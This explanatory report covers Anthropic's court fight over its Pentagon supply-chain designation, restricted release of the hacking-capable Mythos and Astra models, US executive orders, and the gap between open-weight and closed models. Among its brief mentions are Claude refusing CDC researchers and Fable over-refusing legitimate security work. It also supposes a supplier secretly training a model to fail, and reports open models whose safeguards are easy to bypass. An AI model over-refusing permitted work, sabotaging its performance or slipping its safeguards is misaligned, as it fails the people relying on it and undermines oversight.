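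The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers sabotage or interference by "any person", so the majority did not think the government had to show a hostile motive. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, regardless of what the company had said in public. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this law required malicious intent too.

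The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. According to Steptoe, the Washington majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Her only findings about the operation were that an unnamed executive had questioned how the military used Claude, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

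On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, and the two sides had not settled.

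Michael was still defending the ban that day. He told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin described much narrower restrictions. Either Anthropic had since changed its terms or Michael was overstating them.

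### What the government can compel

Most of the powers in this dispute let the government reject a supplier or limit its customers. Only the Defense Production Act might let the government force a company to sell.

| Power | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Choose another supplier | Cannot make a company accept a contract |
| Section 3252, the law in the California case | Keep a supplier out of the military's national security systems | Lin required a risk of sabotage by an adversary |
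| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law in the Washington case | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | The risk must be reasonable, but need not involve bad intent |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners use a model | Give the government no right to use the model itself |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first | May not let the government rewrite a company's terms |

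Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order can face a fine, and its managers can go to prison for up to a year. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

The rules normally let a company refuse an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model without them. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided which side is right.

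Even if the government won that argument, it might get only the models Anthropic had already trained. A better model would take new research. Compelling that research would be much harder than ordering a factory to fill the army's orders first, because a court can't easily tell whether reluctant engineers are doing their best, and the engineers could resign.

Trump would probably need an act of Congress to go further. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law giving the government control of frontier AI, as it did for fissile material in 1946, but the government would probably have to pay the owners.

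The government can still make refusal expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The surviving ban is narrower than Hegseth's original order. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

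In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls this the largest sum ever raised in a stock market listing. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many civilian customers and because Lin had blocked the widest orders. A small company that sold only to the Pentagon would have had to give in or close. The Washington ruling could also affect other American suppliers whose terms restrict how the government uses their products, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

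### What competitors agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said it had kept protections against domestic mass surveillance and against AI directing weapons on its own. The weapons protection applied only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could weaken it by changing its policy. OpenAI soon added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

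In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But he complained that promises tied to existing law add little to that law, and this seems fair for the clause on weapons.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. One company's refusal does little to stop a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere, though the government may lose some time and quality by switching.

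A company has more bargaining power when its model can do something that other models can't. In April federal agencies began working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, its model for finding software weaknesses, while the government was still defending the ban in court. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really consider the company a saboteur.

### Who should decide?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking that business while keeping control over lawful military uses of technology on which operations depend.

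Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. If the suppliers of satellites, radios and fuel all had similar rights, commanders couldn't rely on any of their equipment.

Anthropic's best reply is that "lawful" uses of AI could include mass surveillance. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone location records, without a warrant. Nobody has time to read it all, but AI could combine it into profiles of millions of people. The government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a programme is legal, often in secret. A supplier that refuses to take part can at least force a public argument before the programme starts.

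Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little, though the Pentagon could still object in principle to a company setting them. Unlike a spokesman's assurance, however, a contract might have bound the next administration for as long as it lasted.

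The government's case is strongest for decisions that have to be made during an operation, and Anthropic's is strongest for general limits that both sides know before they sign. Refusing to sell on certain terms leaves the government free to buy from someone else. Secretly training a model to fail would be much worse, because officers would find out only when they needed it to work. But a supplier's limits are a poor substitute for legislation. Amodei's successor could drop Anthropic's limits, and they don't apply to OpenAI or xAI. Congress could write rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that every supplier and president would have to follow.

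### A company with its own army

Anthropic's power looks small next to that of the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the company used the money to pay for more troops and conquests. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British Army. Letters between London and India took months, so the company's officials could start a war before ministers heard of it.

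Parliament got its first real chance to control the company when the company ran short of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that created a governor-general in Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and the army. In 1784 the prime minister, William Pitt, set up a Board of Control that could change the directors' orders on government and war. The directors kept the company's trade and most appointments, which gave them less reason to resist.

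Four years later they refused to pay for four regiments of royal troops that the government wanted to send to India, so Parliament passed a law making them pay. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833, leaving the company to govern India on the Crown's behalf. In 1853 the government gained the power to appoint some of the directors. Much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and troops to the Crown.

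So a state can take control of a company far more powerful than Anthropic, even one with a huge army. But the first and last of these laws were 85 years apart, and Parliament acted mainly when the company needed something. The company had to renew its charter every 20 years and relied on the Royal Navy for protection. AI companies don't have charters that expire, but they do need chips, electricity and permission to build data centres. They also release new models every few months, so if a government took decades to act, its laws would be out of date.

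The people of India also gained no control when the British government took over in 1858. They still had no vote in Britain. Similarly, an American president who misuses AI at home has to worry about the next election, but the foreigners his forces watch or attack can't vote against him.

The East India Company's case also differs from Anthropic's because British ministers wanted to stop the company from using force without permission, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to help the state use force. The comparison would be closer for a company whose AI could do the work of soldiers. Anthropic had no such AI to protect it in 2026, and its ability to keep refusing depended on the courts and on the government's willingness to obey their orders.

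## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, limited to chosen users

While Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, it was also deciding who could use its newest model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. In September OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra widely but reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a few testers. Both companies used restricted release, in which a developer or a government chooses who may use a model or its most dangerous abilities.

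The two companies gave much the same reason. Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. Until recently only a few experts could find the serious ones. A model that finds them quickly can help the people who maintain the software fix them, but it can also help criminals break in.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but invited organisations to use it to search their own software and the open-source software that many others build on. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source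 groups.

Anthropic named eleven outside partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to, but so much of the world's computing depends on their products that any sensible list would have included them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

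On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them mainly because of the harm that an attack on their software could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

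Anthropic soon began to withhold abilities instead of the whole model. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone. Fable partly avoids this lack of safeguards by refusing more than it needs to, which inconveniences honest security workers.

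Those workers can apply for exemptions. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered applicants with a paid account three levels of access. Glasswing's members are moving to one of those levels. By November, vetted biologists could also apply to use the latest Mythos, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model cost about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview had.

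### Astra's testers

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it was still testing (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI rates a model critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at this level (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

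OpenAI withheld less than Anthropic had in April, because customers could still buy Astra for ordinary work. OpenAI said it would allow advanced cybersecurity work first for "a group of testers" and then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson told reporters that a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so its safety policy also determines who can buy one of its most important products.

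| Release | Recipients | Where they are based | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Ten large companies and the Linux Foundation | United States | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, April | More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, June | About 150 unnamed organisations; reportedly also NATO and ENISA | More than 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
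| Mythos 5, when access resumed | An unnamed set of organisations | United States | Anthropic, with US government approval |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities, September | A small group of testers | Not stated | OpenAI |

These announcements don't list American agencies as recipients, but some were working with Anthropic on Mythos by April. Without names, it is impossible to tell how many maintainers of small open-source projects had access, or which countries had no access.

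### Who was left out

Nearly everyone who defends a computer network had no access at first. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against hackers, both had Mythos from the start. A smaller rival without it could lose customers even if its engineers were better.

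Researchers and foreign governments have objected too. Chris Peikert called for academic access, and President Macron complained about the June export order. Small open-source projects have had some help. Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

### The government's part

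President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He decided not to because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. He signed a similar version on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The section creating the scheme does not authorise compulsory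 licences or permits for new models.

The order requires federal agencies to improve their own defences and help others get good tools, including covered models where appropriate. Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, the kind of defenders the first Glasswing list mostly missed. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can check reported flaws and coordinate repairs.

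Ten days later the government issued a compulsory export order, which led Anthropic to turn off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and non-citizens on Anthropic's staff. The executive order's assurance about licences applied only to its own voluntary scheme, so it didn't limit the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department ended the ban on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. The episode might make developers more reluctant to refuse the government's voluntary requests.

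On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this work.

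The accord isn't law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law one day. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law punishes false accounts, and AI audits under the accord have no comparable legal backing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four commitments covers who should receive a restricted model.

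In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had represented the Pentagon in negotiations with Anthropic. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It is also reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents.

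The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't order a company to do anything. But its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered. The force's report is due around the start of February 2027. Both companies had released newer models by mid-November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

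| Step | What companies must do | What they can do voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Nothing | Show models to the government early and choose partners with its help |
| Export directive, 12 to 30 June | Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using two models | Nothing |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing | Monitor models, hire an auditor and set up a board committee |
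| Super Intelligence Force, October | Nothing | Give information and advice |

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when task force members met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

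### Time to repair

The case for restricted release is strong in the short run. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to repair every serious one, so giving a new tool to both at once would probably favour the attacker. Anthropic's own staff were worried before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft the company accidentally leaked warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

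The benefits also reach many people who never use the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where nobody has Mythos. In this respect restricted release differs from a monopoly on a weapon, which protects only its holder and perhaps some allies.

How much safer people are depends on what happens after a flaw is found. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, about 200 for each of the original members. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic gave the number found but not the number repaired, and called checking, reporting and repairing them the new bottleneck. A hospital may not be able to update old equipment at all, and a thief who steals the list of flaws can use any that haven't been repaired.

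The head start is also short. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, and open-weight versions could follow. If that is right, restricting access will become less useful between December 2026 and June 2027. Banks and governments often take longer than six to twelve months to replace old software.

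### Choosing without public rules

The main objection to restricted release is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose which defenders get the best tools, while also selling security services and having investors and partners among the possible recipients. Nobody has shown that either company favoured organisations it has ties to over more vulnerable ones. But outsiders couldn't easily find out if it had, because they can't see most of the recipients' names or compare accepted applicants with rejected ones.

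Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because thieves could use a published list of everyone with Mythos to choose which employees to target. But a company could safely publish how many recipients it has in each country and industry, and how many applicants it turned down and why. The October programme is an improvement because defenders no longer have to wait for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who gets in.

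Giving the government a larger role makes the choice more accountable only if the public can see what officials do. Under the June order, the test for whether a model is covered is classified, and the NSA's director applies it. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so if it used its 30 days to look for flaws, it might want to keep some of them secret. The order doesn't require it to report them all, and the existing American process for deciding whether to disclose flaws is mostly secret too.

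For years the NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret and used it for spying. It told Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that somebody had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a fix in March. The thieves published the tool that exploited the flaw in April, and in May hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England and hit computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, far more of those computers would probably have been safe.

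The stakes would be higher with a model that finds thousands of such flaws, and in the worst case a group with sole access to it might use it to seize power. That danger is a reason to have several independent holders and to let somebody outside the companies and the security agencies see who they are, but it doesn't make immediate release to everyone a better idea. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. The auditors that companies promised to hire by the end of December have the narrower job of checking that each company's safety controls work.

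## Open-weight models and the case for wide access

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that Anthropic and OpenAI kept over Mythos and Astra. It can't choose who uses the model, monitor what they do with it or take it back. Supporters see this as the main advantage of open weights, because no government or supplier can easily do those things either.

### The advocates' case

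Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open-weight models in July 2024, in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model. He compared AI to Linux, the free operating system that outside programmers improved until it overtook commercial rivals. He wrote that businesses want to train models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or rules. He added that giving models away cost Meta less than it would cost a competitor, because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to them.

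On safety, Zuckerberg expected large institutions with many chips to hold off small groups that misused the same models. So even his argument for spreading AI relies on some institutions staying much stronger than everyone else.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, worried more about politics. In October 2023 he wrote on X that if regulation eliminated open models, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what people see online. He has also said that people need a choice of AI assistants for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers. The French developer Mistral promised an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" when it launched its first model in September 2023, but five months later it did not release the weights of its best model.

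Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a more cautious academic case for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave, and that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra danger compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. They found too little research to say how large this risk was. But they were writing about models that could do far less than those of 2026.

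The advocates also say outsiders can find faults in a model whose weights they can examine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about the text a model was trained on, which most open developers don't release. A fault in an open model is also harder to fix, because the developer can't update copies that other people already have.

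### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models in general ability. For each day since the start of the year, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. A similar study in October 2025 found an average gap of three months.

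The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

AISI tested hacking ability instead. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a model released almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated attack it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not led the field even when it was new. AISI's summary figure of four to seven months therefore slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. Through most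 of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results for GLM-5.2. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. Raschka measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open model. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

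| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
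| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General ability | 177 days |

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved a lot, as they did at hacking in April. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. GLM-5.3 then reached 54.4 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

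In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that its safeguards were easy to get round. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the British and American institutes had found much the same about the safeguards on Kimi K3. In June Anthropic had expected competitors to take six to twelve months to reach this capability, but by Anthropic's account one open-weight developer took less than four.

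The gap may widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because Washington has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies are also guarding against distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it. If they do rely on it, open models would improve more slowly without the closed models they compete with.

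### Running a model and deciding to publish it

Downloading the weights is free, but running a large model is expensive. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,100 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming computer has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. Holding the weights requires 14 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $420,000, not counting electricity or engineers.

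Smaller models help widen access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models of a year or less before. Most businesses that want a large open model pay a hosting company to run it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for its business customers in late March. OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

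David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that open AI does little to reduce the largest companies' dominance, since they own the data centres it runs on. That seems right about who earns money from computing, but it is less convincing about control. A customer can move an open model from one host to another, while only Anthropic can decide to offer Claude.

A few companies also decide whether any open models are available to download. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish most of the best ones, but Alibaba offers some versions of its Qwen models only as a service. A year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026, then published a version called Muse Spark Open in October. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight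 gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes this as an attempt to win back developers from Chinese competitors.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it, which would have helped Anthropic's foreign customers in June, when the American export order cut them off. But a country that builds on Kimi still depends on its developer, Moonshot AI, for newer models.

### Who has benefited so far

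Open models are much cheaper. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both an open and a closed model could always solve. At advertised prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. These were all hacking tasks, so the gap might differ for other work. Competition should keep the price of open models low, because any hosting company can offer the same model and undercut the others.

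People in rich countries still use AI more than people in poor ones. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with about 14 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap had widened slightly during the year. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The gap can still widen because fast growth from a small base may add fewer users. Microsoft also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, which suggests that a free chatbot reaches people whom paid ones don't.

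Large firms also use AI more than small ones do. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that about 55 per cent of large companies used some form of AI in 2025, compared with about 17 per cent of those with 10 to 49 employees. Companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise, which cheaper models alone won't solve.

Studies of individual workers have produced conflicting results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025). Agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The assistant had in effect learned the best agents' habits and passed them on.

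In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI seems to narrow gaps when everyone does similar work and the right answers are known, but it may widen them when users have to tell good advice from bad.

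Both studies used OpenAI's closed models. Many of the benefits that advocates attribute to open weights require only cheap access to a model, which a company can provide without releasing the weights, as long as it is willing and its government allows it.

### Using AI and having a say over it

Sam Altman told a podcaster in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He wants society to steer AI instead. His own company keeps its strongest models closed, and its hundreds of millions of users have no vote on what it trains.

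Open weights give some people more of a say in how a model behaves. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, avoided questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A month later, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could prevent it.

But only people who can retrain a model and afford the chips have this kind of say, and only over their own copy. Perplexity had no influence over what DeepSeek would build next or how a police force might use R1. A clerk whose employer replaces half the office with AI has no more say if the model is open than if it is closed. Laws, elections and unions could give her a say in either case.

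### The case for few hands

Altman also thinks that fear of dangerous AI could leave a few people in charge, because frightened people may trade liberty for safety. The fear has a mathematical basis, because adding holders of a dangerous technology raises the chance of a catastrophe. If each of N holders independently has a chance q of causing one over some period, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

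Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who could each destroy civilisation by pushing a button, and who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pushing it by accident. The chance that none of them pushes it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.66 per cent, so the chance of disaster is 99.3 per cent. Those 500 people would be only one in 20 million in a population of ten billion.

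| Chance for each holder | 5 holders | 50 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Going from five holders to 500 is safe only if each of the 500 is about a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster than each of the five. That reduction would be hard to achieve, particularly for accidents. Torres points out that kind people aren't obviously less likely to make mistakes.

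The holders of AI would probably not be independent, however. If all 500 ran copies of one model with the same hidden fault, they might all fail together or not at all, and the risk would be nearer 1 per cent than 99.3. Uncertainty about how dangerous the technology is also lowers the combined risk. If the risk is the same for every holder, and is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster with 500 holders is about 50 per cent. Dependence can also increase the risk, since competitors may cut corners to keep up with one another, and then each new holder raises the risk for all the rest.

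Holders also differ in capability. If five leading developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and 495 weaker groups each have a chance of one in 100,000, the total is about 5.4 per cent, only slightly more than the 4.9 per cent for the five alone. This is the best argument for publishing models that are a few months behind. It fails once an old model is good enough to do terrible harm, because a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would still be dangerous after a better one came out. Better defences might contain the harm, but only if defenders had used the delay to build them.

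The formula also leaves out how power changes the people who hold it. Kemp argues that the largest dangers so far, such as the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, have come from a few powerful organisations. If a single holder of AI had a 40 per cent chance of using it disastrously because nobody could stop that holder, the world would be no safer than with 50 holders who each had a 1 per cent chance.

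Only states have ever had nuclear weapons, so history can't show what thousands of private owners would have done with them. The failed attacks by Aum Shinrikyo suggest that at least one owner would have used them.

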